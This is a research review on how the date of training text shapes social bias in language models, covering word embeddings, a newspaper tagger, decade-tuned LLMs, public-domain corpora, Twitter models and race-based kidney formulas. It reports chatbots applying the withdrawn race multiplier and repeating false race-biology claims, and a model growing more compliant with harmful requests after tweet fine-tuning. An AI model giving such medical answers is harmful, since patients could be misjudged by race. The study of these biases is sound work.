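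Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used the same property to study the past in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They compared vectors made separately from the text of each decade of the 20th century. They scored each occupation as its distance from words for men minus its distance from words for women, so a negative score means a closer link with men. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% female, whichever decade the text came from. The average score moved towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered these occupations.

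The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames also changed, from words such as "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910 to "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. Co-author James Zou told Stanford News (2018) that researchers could use word vectors "as a microscope" to study historical changes in stereotypes.

Garg and colleagues also made word vectors from the *Times* archive. From 1988 to 2005, words related to Islam were always closer to words such as "terror" and "bomb" than words related to Christianity were. The gap grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The study left out Black Americans because it identified groups by surname, and the typical surnames of Black and white Americans are nearly the same.

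### What the label "blacks" responds to

*Times* staff gave the label "blacks" to 22,332 articles, 1.2% of the archive, making it the 52nd most common label. A separate label, "blacks (in US)", appeared on 9,317. Use of the "blacks" label closely followed use of the word "blacks" in the articles (a correlation of 0.82). Both the label and the word, which was the tagger's best clue, became less common between 1987 and 2007.

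Bhargava and colleagues ran the tagger on four sets of articles:

| Set | Articles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | *Times* archive, labelled "blacks" by staff |
| B | 5,000 | *Times* archive, without that label |
| C | 437 | US outlets serving Black communities, April 2023 |
| D | 8,163 | National US outlets such as *USA Today*, April 2023 |

To find out which words affected the scores most, the researchers used LIME on 20 articles from each set that scored above 0.2. LIME makes slightly altered copies of an article, here 1,000, and records how the score changes. It then fits a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If copies with the word "racism" averaged 0.35 and otherwise similar copies without it averaged 0.10, the word would get a weight of about 0.25. The formula assumes that each word affects the score independently, so it only approximates what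 the tagger does.

The words that raised the score included "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". No words for Asian Americans, Jewish people or LGBTQ+ people were among them, but with only 20 articles per set, those words may not have appeared in the articles at all.

The researchers also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each set. Those from the labelled *Times* articles and the national outlets were largely about police, juries and lawsuits. Those from Black outlets covered a wider range of topics, with less about policing and more about individual people. Among stories that scored above 0.2, those from Black outlets had lower scores than those in any other set, including *Times* articles that staff had not labelled "blacks".

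The tagger learned from one large general newspaper, and Black outlets write about Black people differently. This is a likelier reason that Black outlets scored lower than national ones than the age of the training text, which cannot by itself explain the gap because both sets of stories date from the same month. Black outlets may also have less need to mention race, since their readers can often take it for granted. But the comparison leaves out stories that scored below 0.2, so it doesn't show how many relevant stories the tagger missed.

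### Six recent stories

The best-known results come from a very small sample. Bhargava and colleagues picked eight recent articles on subjects where they suspected the tagger would make mistakes, and they give results for six:

| Subject | Outlet | Score for "blacks" |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Asian discrimination during COVID-19 | CNN | 0.04 |
| Anti-Asian discrimination during COVID-19 | Fox News | 0.35 |
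| Black Lives Matter (three stories) | CNN (two) and Fox News (one) | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Black Lives Matter fundraising | Fox News | 0.02 |

The Fox News story about anti-Asian discrimination got the label mainly because it contained the word "racism". The tagger treated the CNN story as health coverage. Neither story could have received a label about Asian people, because the archive's Asian-related labels were too rare to be among the 600. Part of this error therefore comes from the builders' decision about which labels to keep, not from the age of the articles.

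The word "Black" raised the scores of the three Black Lives Matter stories that got the label more than any other word did, so the tagger may have matched a familiar word rather than anything specific to the movement. The fourth story, which mostly used the acronym "BLM", did not get the label. The movement began in 2013, after the *Times* archive ended, and in older American news "BLM" usually meant the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency. This is the study's clearest case of an error caused by old training data, and hate-speech detectors have similar trouble with new terms. Training on recent stories would probably correct it.

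Savage (2025), in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, writes that the tagger entirely missed stories that used only "BLM", but the researchers report just one such story. They chose their six articles because they expected the tagger to make mistakes on them, so the results can show that a mistake is possible but not how common it is.

A better way to test the effect of the training text's age would be to train the same tagger on *Times* articles from a later period and run both versions on the same stories. Bhargava and colleagues did not do this. They recommend that newsrooms test such tools on current articles before adopting them.

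### Models trained on novels from seven decades

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, varied the date of the training text. They collected 593 popular novels, mostly bestsellers, published from 1950 to 2019, with 64 to 97 from each decade. They then trained a separate copy of three existing models (Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B) on each decade's novels, producing 21 models in all.

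The researchers gave every model the openings of sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" and collected 50 completions of each. GPT-4 then sorted the completions by the gender, sexual orientation, race or religion they implied. In a check of 50 cases, it was right in 92%. These are some of the results for Llama 3, as a share of all completions:

| Decade of novels | CEO is a woman | Woman's partner is a woman | Mathematician is Black | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
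|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 2% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 0% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 6% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 12% | 6% | 48% |

Training on newer novels led the model to produce more female CEOs and more same-sex couples, as legacy bias would lead one to expect. But it also led to fewer Black mathematicians and more Muslim vandals. On those two prompts, replacing the novels of the 1950s with those of the 2010s would have made the model worse. The paper reports similar trends for the other two models.

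With 50 completions per prompt, each percentage point is half a completion, so small changes mean little. The number of female CEOs rose from 4 to 11 between the first decade and the last, which chance could just about explain. The changes for Black mathematicians (from 14 to 3) and Muslim vandals (from 11 to 24) are harder to explain by chance.

Madhusudan and colleagues link the 2000s rise in Muslim vandals, from 26% to 38% of completions, to attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the rise amounts to six completions, and the figure had already reached 36% with novels from the 1980s.

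The researchers conclude that the biases come mainly from the books, because three different models ended up with similar ones. Averaged across the decades, the nurse was a woman in 69% to 73% of completions, depending on the model. But two details suggest that the original training still had a considerable effect. The word "CEO" does not occur in the 1950s novels, so anything a model wrote about a CEO must have come partly from its original training. And after training on those novels, Llama 3 described the mathematician as Black more often than as white (28% against 20%), which seems unlikely to reflect 1950s bestsellers.

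Most of the novelists were men, but the imbalance was smaller in recent decades, so some of the trends may reflect the novelists' gender rather than the date of the novels.

### Public-domain corpora

Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes can train on text whose copyright has expired, but most of that text is old. According to *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, copyright law and publishing history make text from before 1931 especially easy to obtain.

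The largest open collection is Common Corpus, with about 2 trillion tokens. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Corpus* that 886 billion of these, or 44%, come from books, newspapers and other cultural works whose copyright has expired. They say the public-domain books and periodicals are at least 80 years old and warn that models trained on them without filtering would reproduce harmful language. The rest of the collection includes much newer material, such as scientific papers and computer code.

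Filters made for web pages work badly on old text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examined an earlier version of Common Corpus, whose text came mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing toxicity detector gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "army" and "fear". In one set of old newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal, so a blocklist like C4's would have removed harmless pages.

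They therefore built their own detector, called Celadon. It rates a passage from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. The ratings it learned from came from the model Llama 3.1, which the researchers had compared with human ratings of only 15 passages. What happens to a passage depends on its scores:

- Passages with a total of 3 or less stay as they are, unless a single category scores 3.
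- Those with a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in a single category, get a written content warning.
- A language model rewrites the worst passages, those with a total of 7 or more, to remove the offensive content.

These thresholds are lenient because the researchers did not want to lose scarce text or its historical character. They define a score of 2 as a passage that clearly expresses biased beliefs about a group but is not overly aggressive. A page that calmly describes a race as inferior could therefore score 2 for race and 0 for everything else and stay in the corpus unchanged, even though this calm, respectable kind of prejudice is what value-lock would preserve.

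More old text is becoming available. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library. In the wider collection, 89% of the volumes with a usable date appeared between 1820 and 1920. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) adds billions of tokens from historical newspapers, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the trading firm Jane Street. Both releases carry warnings about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the text.

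Some researchers want a model to reflect old views so that they can study the period. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from the Harvard books. The model still showed some knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced this to journals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first issue, so later volumes passed the date filter. A catalogue date can make text look older than it is, just as a crawl date can make it look newer.

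*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. One model continued a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The training text is certainly old, so its age is a much more convincing cause here than in the case of African American English. But this is a single example, and the prompt introduced the subject.

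Old text of this kind makes up a much smaller share of the training data for most large models. Langlais and colleagues note that recent models with published details were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. If a developer added all 886 billion tokens of Common Corpus's cultural works to a corpus of that size, they would be about 2% to 6% of the total. The risk is greatest for models whose developers use public-domain text alone.

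## Withdrawn race-based formulas in medical answers

Until September 2021, the standard US formula for kidney function gave Black patients a higher score than other patients with the same blood test result. Specialists then withdrew the adjustment, but the papers and web pages that taught it stayed online. The change has a known date, which makes it a better test than most for checking whether models keep repeating guidance the profession has dropped.

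### The kidney formula

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and call the result eGFR. A low eGFR means poor kidney function. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* gives the 2009 and 2021 formulas in full. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 formula comes to

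eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age

and laboratories multiplied the result by 1.159 if he was Black.

A task force of the two main US kidney organisations told laboratories to remove the multiplier immediately, according to ACP Internist's *NKF-ASN task force issues final report on use of race* (2021). The American Society of Nephrology (2021) announced that a version refitted without race would replace it. Refitting also changed the other numbers slightly:

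eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Suppose a white man and a Black man are both 45 and have a creatinine level of 3.8. The 2009 formula gives the white man 18.0 and the Black man 18.0 × 1.159, or 20.9. The 2021 formula gives both men 19.1.

The difference matters because the US transplant network, OPTN, lets patients who are not yet on dialysis begin accruing waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR is 20 or less. Under the 2009 formula, only the white man would qualify.

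OPTN banned race-based eGFR calculations from its policies in July 2022. Since January 2023 it has required transplant programmes to identify Black candidates who lost waiting time because of these calculations. More than 21,000 people had their waiting times corrected, by just over a year and a half on average, according to the American Kidney Fund. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) describes a study that linked the corrections to more transplants for Black patients.

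*CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European laboratory federation has not adopted the 2021 formula and still supports the 2009 one, but without the multiplier. The review adds that the 2021 formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in others. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* reports a concern that lower estimates could lead doctors to give Black patients too little chemotherapy. A model could therefore reasonably cite either formula, depending on the country, but it should no longer recommend the multiplier as current practice.

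### Four chatbots in 2023

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude on nine questions between May and August 2023. The researchers asked each model every question five times, for 45 answers per model. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

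| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| Kidney function | ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended using race in some runs, even when the question did not mention it |
| Lung capacity | All four models gave race-based answers when asked about a Black man or woman, but none did when the question left out race |
| Skin thickness | All four models described differences between Black and white skin that do not exist |
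| Pain threshold | GPT-4 correctly reported no difference in every run, while Claude sometimes claimed a biological one |
| Brain size | All four models correctly said that there is no difference |

Some answers about kidney function justified the multiplier with the claim that Black people have different muscle mass and therefore more creatinine. Omiye and colleagues call this claim false. One GPT-4 answer put normal lung function 10% to 15% lower in Black people than in white people of the same age and size.

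The false claims often appeared in only some of the five runs. Five runs are enough to show that a model can make a claim, but too few to rule out that it does. A model that makes a false claim in 20% of its answers has about a one-in-three chance of not making it in any of five runs (0.8^5 = 0.33).

ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, the month the task force made its announcement. The data probably included almost nothing about the new formula, so ChatGPT's kidney answers may reflect the near absence of the correction rather than the greater volume of older text.

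### Retests and newer models

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Its answers on lung capacity and brain size were sound, but it recommended race-based eGFR calculators and repeated the myth about skin thickness. Most reviewers missed both errors. Only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged the skin answer. Human feedback from such reviewers would probably not have corrected either error.

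Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the race multiplier that models apply in practice. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted a formula of the same form as the 2009 one to the models' estimates. Taking logarithms turns the formula's multiplications into additions, so ordinary regression can estimate the effect of race separately from the other factors.

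| Source | Multiplier for Black patients | An eGFR of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the withdrawn multiplier, and Claude exceeded it. Claude's figure is closer to 1.212, the multiplier in a still older formula that *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, a Brazilian consensus statement, also lists. Claude may have learned from text about both formulas, though this is a guess. GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7 while the 2009 formula's averaged 97.4, so the models were not simply calculating that formula. They seem to have learned that Black patients get higher results without learning the rest of the arithmetic.

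A September 2021 cut-off probably does not explain Claude's result, because Anthropic released the tested version in October 2024. Gemini, a model from the same period, almost eliminated the multiplier, but the study cannot show whether this was due to newer text or post-training. All the prompts stated the patient's race, which may have made the models more likely to use it.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Omiye's questions or Han's measurement on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain how often current chatbots still apply the multiplier.

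The evidence on pain is better. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The models assessed the same cases with the patient's race and sex changed. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant, and every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. Fifty of the cases came from Q-Pain, a test set on which earlier researchers had found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

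Post-training is a likely reason for the improvement, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 had none. A learned caution about racial labels does not fully explain it, because the models also treated patients alike when only a name suggested their race. But the results for opioid prescriptions were less precise, and gaps of about 20 percentage points remained possible in one part of the study. A model that rates pain fairly could still give the wrong answer when someone asks for a kidney formula.

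Newer models do not do better on every test of racial bias in medicine. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* examined how models assign race to patients with 18 conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini misrepresented the real racial distribution for 78% of the conditions and DeepSeek-R1 for 89%, compared with 67% for GPT-4 in earlier research. Both newer models overrepresented Black patients among those with conditions such as lupus and sarcoidosis. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described a disease as "more prevalent in" a group without giving figures, so the model may have turned a real difference in risk into a stereotype.

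### How old statements can outnumber a correction

The 2009 formula was current for about 12 years, and the 2021 formula has been in use for about five. If people had published the same number of pages about eGFR each year since 2009, 12 out of 17 pages (71%) would predate the change. A model that matched those proportions would usually give the old formula, and pages from after the change would not catch up until 2033. The real proportions are unknown, but the example shows why a correction can stay in the minority long after everyone in the field has accepted it.

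New pages can also repeat the old formula. An article announcing the removal of the multiplier has to mention it, and researchers who study older patient records still need it. The metformin paper prints the 2009 formula with "1.159 if Black" and uses it as the reference for data from 2014 to 2024. Keeping only recent pages would not filter out this paper.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for such an imbalance in Dolma, the public training corpus of the OLMo 2 model. They searched it for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a medical question, and found that older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones. They also tested eight models on 512 questions for which an updated review had reached a different verdict. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated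 urinary infections in children, but the 2019 update found that they may help.

The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Vladika and colleagues interpret this as reliance on old knowledge, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. OLMo 2 also matched the newest verdicts slightly better than the outdated ones, with F1 scores of 33.2 and 29.3, even though its corpus mentions older reviews more often. The imbalance in the text is well documented, but these results are only weak evidence that it affects the answers.

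*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence from 721 questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 usually chose the current recommendation (71% of the time), but old guidance was a major source of its errors. It chose the outdated recommendation 15% of the time and the other two wrong answers a combined 3%, which made it about ten times as likely to choose the outdated recommendation as either of the others.

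Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cut-off dates. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text. But the models were much worse at recalling superseded guidelines, which would be surprising if old text simply outweighed new text. The questions also specified the guideline's year, which someone who just asks how to calculate eGFR does not do.

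Adding search tools changed GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by between −3 and +6 percentage points, so access to newer text does not guarantee a better answer. Models can also fail to apply a correction fully when they are given one. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of the changes but fully applied only 78%. Many failures were omissions, such as leaving out a condition for who should receive a treatment. In a smaller model the researchers studied in detail, only 6% of answers retained outdated content.

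### Beliefs that were never medical guidance

The myth about skin thickness needs a different explanation because it spread without official guidance, unlike the multiplier, which came from guidance that later changed. Omiye and colleagues cite a study from 2000 that measured similar skin thickness in Black and white women, so a correction had been available for more than 20 years when they tested the chatbots. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because asking the models to "tell me about" the differences implies that there are some.

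People still believe claims like this. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro on 11 false statements about race and biology from an earlier study of 222 medical students and residents. The trainees rated 12% of the statements as possibly true or more likely, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 24% for Gemini Pro. Each prompt described a particular trainee's age, sex and year of training, so the models may partly have been imitating a trainee's likely answers. Even so, the trainees' own answers show that recent writing, as well as old text, can be a source of such beliefs.

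Researchers could distinguish outdated guidance from a persistent false belief by training the same model on different selections of text:

- Removing pages from before September 2021 should greatly reduce use of the kidney multiplier, but it should have much less effect on the skin myth if people still repeat it.
- Keeping only medical textbooks and guidelines should reduce the skin myth. It could strengthen the multiplier, because these were the sources that taught it.

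An easier test is to ask an existing model which kidney formula US doctors used in 2015 and which they use now. If it answers both correctly but applies the multiplier when the question gives no date, it has learned the correction and still defaults to the old rule. If it includes the multiplier in both answers, it probably never learned that the rule changed.

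## Twitter models retrained every three months

To test whether the age of training text affects how a model treats people, researchers need models that differ only in the date of their text. In *TimeLMs* (2022), Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues released a series of models that comes close. They started with RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model with about 110 million parameters, and trained it further on 90 million tweets posted up to the end of 2019. Every three months from then on, they trained the latest version on another 4.2 million tweets and released the result.

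The sampling method stayed the same, which makes the batches easier to compare than Kabir's three copies of Wikipedia. The researchers collected tweets containing very common English words every five minutes around the clock, leaving out retweets, links and advertisements. They then removed near-duplicates and tweets from the most active 1% of users, many of whom were probably bots. They used Twitter's own label to select English tweets, which may have excluded some AAE, since Twitter's language identifier often missed short Black-aligned tweets in Blodgett and O'Connor's test.

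### How quickly the models age

Loureiro and colleagues hid each word of a tweet in turn and recorded the probability p that a model gave to the right word. Their measure, pseudo-perplexity, is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

for a text of n words. A model that gave every hidden word a probability of 0.2 would score 5, and a lower score is better.

| Newest tweets in training | Score on early 2020 tweets | Score on early 2021 tweets | Score on late 2021 tweets |
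|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 4.52 | 4.86 | 5.14 |
| Early 2021 | 4.51 | 4.44 | 4.77 |
| Late 2021 | 4.47 | 4.35 | 4.46 |

The early 2020 model did almost 14% worse on tweets from late 2021 than on tweets from its own period. The updates also changed the models' predictions. The top prediction for the blank in "So glad I'm ___ vaccinated" was "not" in early 2020 and "fully" by the spring of 2021.

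Each update gives the model both more text and newer text, so the researchers tried to separate the two effects. Adding a second batch from the third quarter of 2021 improved the score on late 2021 tweets by 0.03, while adding a batch from the fourth quarter improved it by 0.10. Newer text helped about three times as much as more text of the same age.

The late 2021 model also predicts early 2020 tweets slightly better than the early 2020 model does, so the updates add to the model's earlier learning without replacing it. The newest batch makes up only 3% of the tweets the late 2021 model has learned from. If a bias stays the same from one model to the next, the tweets may not have changed, or the new batch may have been too small to make a difference.

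### Bias scores from 2020 to 2022

Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, tested the 11 quarterly models from March 2020 to September 2022. They used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar set of test sentences about gender, race, religion and profession. Their measure, called AULA, gives each sentence the score

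(1/n) Σ a_i ln P(word i | whole sentence)

where a_i is the word's attention weight, a measure of how much the model uses that word in processing the sentence. Dividing by n, the number of words, keeps the measure from penalising a sentence just for being long. Zhou and colleagues give bias scores as percentages, so 50 is neutral and a higher score means more stereotyping.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on models trained on American English from 1810 to 2000, one for each decade.

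| Test and subject | Average score, 2020–2022 | Standard deviation, 2020–2022 | Standard deviation, 1810–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all subjects | 45.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 38.5 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, sexual orientation | 62.6 | 5.4 | 12.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 48.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| StereoSet, all subjects | 57.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| StereoSet, religion | 56.0 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
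| StereoSet, gender | 58.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| StereoSet, race | 56.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The overall scores hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, while scores for some individual subjects changed much more. Zhou and colleagues reasonably warn developers not to rely on an overall score. But the two tests gave conflicting results for race. It was the least stable subject on CrowS-Pairs and the most stable on StereoSet, and the models leaned against racial stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs but towards them on StereoSet.

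Chance could explain much of the change in the TimeLMs scores. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten copies of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The copies' overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 on a revised CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, only slightly less than the TimeLMs scores varied over time. Their scores on physical appearance spanned 19 points. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring methods differ, but it suggests that changes of this size can occur without any change in the training text.

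Religious bias on StereoSet showed the clearest trend, rising from about 51 to 63. If that rise is real, newer tweets made the models less fair. However, each model's training starts from the previous model, so a chance shift in one quarter can carry over into the next and look like a trend.

The overall StereoSet score varied about as much across the historical models, which cover 190 years, as it did across the Twitter models, which cover two and a half. Since the score is so similar for text from 1810 and text from 2000, it is unlikely to reveal a change in attitudes between 2020 and 2022.

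### Whether the tweets and the models moved together

Zhou and colleagues also measured the tone of the tweets themselves. For each of eight groups, such as women or Christians, they collected tweets that contained typical names or terms and used a classifier to label each tweet positive, negative or neutral. A group's negativity score is

100 × negative tweets / (positive tweets + negative tweets)

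The models' biases mostly did not match the sentiment of the tweets. Negativity fell for both Black-associated and white-associated names between June 2020 and June 2021, while the models' racial bias score stayed level until March 2021 and peaked in December 2021. Tweets with Jewish or Christian terms were mostly negative, yet on CrowS-Pairs the models tended to favor sentences that went against religious stereotypes. The closest match was on age, where negativity about older people and the models' age bias both rose between December 2021 and March 2022.

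The two measures may capture different things. A tweet condemning an attack on Jewish students is negative in tone but not hostile to Jewish people. A model's score depends on which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability, and the tone of tweets about a group does not necessarily affect that.

The result for gender has a more basic problem, because the paper reports two conflicting scores for men's names. Women's names scored between 58 and 64 in every quarter and men's between 30 and 33, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that tweets consistently favoured men. To check for chance variation, they also scored five random samples from the first quarter of 2020. Men's names scored about 60 in those samples, but 30 in the main results for the same quarter. Women's names scored about 62 in both. If 60 is correct, the gender gap almost disappears.

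### What an update costs

Zhou and colleagues did not train extra models to check for chance variation because of the computing time required, which they put at about 15 days on eight Nvidia V100 processors for one small model. In Loureiro's paper, that figure is for the first model, trained on 90 million tweets. If training time is proportional to the number of tweets, a quarterly update with 4.2 million tweets would take about 134 processor-hours, or 17 hours on the same eight processors.

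*Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) also estimates that each update takes 134 processor-hours. At 0.3 kilowatts per processor and 0.153 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for British electricity, each update produces 6.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Four updates a year produce about as much as driving 230 kilometres.

To find out whether the updates helped, they tested all 12 models released by September 2022 on the seven tasks of TweetEval, which include recognising hate speech, irony and emotion in tweets. They trained each model on each task's labelled tweets five times with different random seeds and averaged the F1 scores. For comparison, they did the same with RoBERTa and with BERTweet, which had been trained on tweets but had not been updated.

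| Model | Average of seven tasks | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 61.0 | 39.5 |
| TimeLMs, end of 2019 | 64.3 | 50.6 |
| TimeLMs, late 2020 | 63.6 | 48.4 |
| TimeLMs, late 2021 | 63.9 | 46.8 |
| TimeLMs, September 2022 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| BERTweet, larger version | 66.6 | 49.4 |

Training on tweets improved RoBERTa, but newer tweets brought no further gain. Hate-speech scores fell by almost five points, though they varied by about three points between repeated runs.

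Attanasio and colleagues caution that the tasks may be a poor test of updating. All the TweetEval tweets date from 2018 or earlier, so information about events in 2021 doesn't help a model classify them. The researchers therefore added 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election, labelled for hateful or offensive language. The model updated in the last quarter of 2020 was the closest in date to these tweets but did worst. This is better evidence than the TweetEval results, but it comes from a single dataset. The researchers also trained every model on labelled election tweets, from which an older model could have learned the relevant names and slogans.

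They conclude that very little evidence justifies the cost of updating, and that either the method or the benchmarks could be the reason. They also cite a 2021 study of Reddit by Röttger and Pierrehumbert, in which updated models predicted new text better but did little better on classification tasks.

The comparison of emissions is less persuasive because it includes every quarterly update to the latest model but leaves out BERTweet's original training. On that basis, the latest model reportedly produced 187 times as much carbon dioxide as the larger BERTweet. None of these tests measured fairness, so a model could match another's average score and still treat some groups better or worse.

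### Larger models

These results apply only loosely to today's leading models. GPT-3 is about 1,600 times the size of a TimeLMs model, and chatbots also go through post-training. Di Bonaventura and colleagues note that earlier work on adapting hate-speech detectors to newer language used only BERT-type models or older designs.

Bias also seems to stay stable in somewhat larger models. Yahia and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters at many points in their training. In one with a billion parameters, bias scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly level, even through post-training. If associations form that early, a few million new tweets at the end may have little effect on them, whatever the tweets contain. But these scores are based on the probabilities a model assigns to test sentences, so they don't show whether its decisions about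 people also stay the same.

The choice of sources also affects bias, though not in a consistent direction. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit text. Leaving Reddit out brought gender bias scores closer to neutral on both tests, but it moved racial bias scores in opposite directions.

A small amount of social media text can still change other behaviour in a larger model. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained Llama 3 8B further on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets, followed by a short round of instruction training. The model's risk score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 61 to 89 with short, popular tweets, and to 68 with long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. Tweets that a language model had judged to be good quality also raised the score to 84, so part of the damage probably came from the retraining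 itself. The study did not measure bias against groups, but its results suggest that developers who add recent posts should consider how they choose them as well as how new they are.

### Whether newer posts are fairer

Zhou's data end in September 2022, a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The company cut off researchers' access to its data in 2023, which ended their collection of tweets. The finding of stable bias therefore does not cover text from X under its new owner.

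The site's users have changed since then. Gottfried and Park report that the share of Democrats using it fell from 26% in 2023 to 19% in 2025, while the share of Republicans rose from 20% to 24%. In 2026, according to Pew Research Center, 23% of men and 14% of women used X, so men made up roughly 62% of its adult US users. Black adults were more likely to use it (25%) than white adults (16%). Newer posts could therefore include much writing by Black Americans and still under-represent women. As with Reddit, though, these surveys don't measure how much each group posts.

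The political shift on X could also affect these models. In Feng's experiment, right-leaning training text made detectors slightly worse at catching attacks on some groups, including Black people. But a change in who uses X doesn't necessarily change the content of most posts.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, compared English-language posts from before and after Musk's purchase of Twitter, between January 2022 and June 2023. Posts with hateful slurs rose by about 50%, from an estimated 2,179 a week to 3,246, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42% and those with transphobic slurs by 260%. The rise began shortly before the purchase, and the researchers do not attribute it to any particular policy.

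The researchers found these posts with a list of slurs and the Perspective detector, which handles reclaimed words poorly. In a check of 100 posts, however, 91 were clearly harmful. Errors could explain a 50% rise only if their share had grown enormously.

Older tweets were not well moderated either. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) covers five months around Twitter's change of ownership. The previous moderation team was still in place for about the first month, but even then Twitter did not promptly remove the most obvious violent hate.

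The slurs alone would probably have little effect on a model trained on a random sample. Hickey's sample of ordinary posts, which covers only those containing one of three common words, corresponds to 18.4 million posts per week after the purchase. At that ratio of hateful posts to ordinary ones, a batch of 4.2 million posts would contain at most about 740 hateful ones. Subtler hostility is probably much more common, but searching for slurs would not find it.

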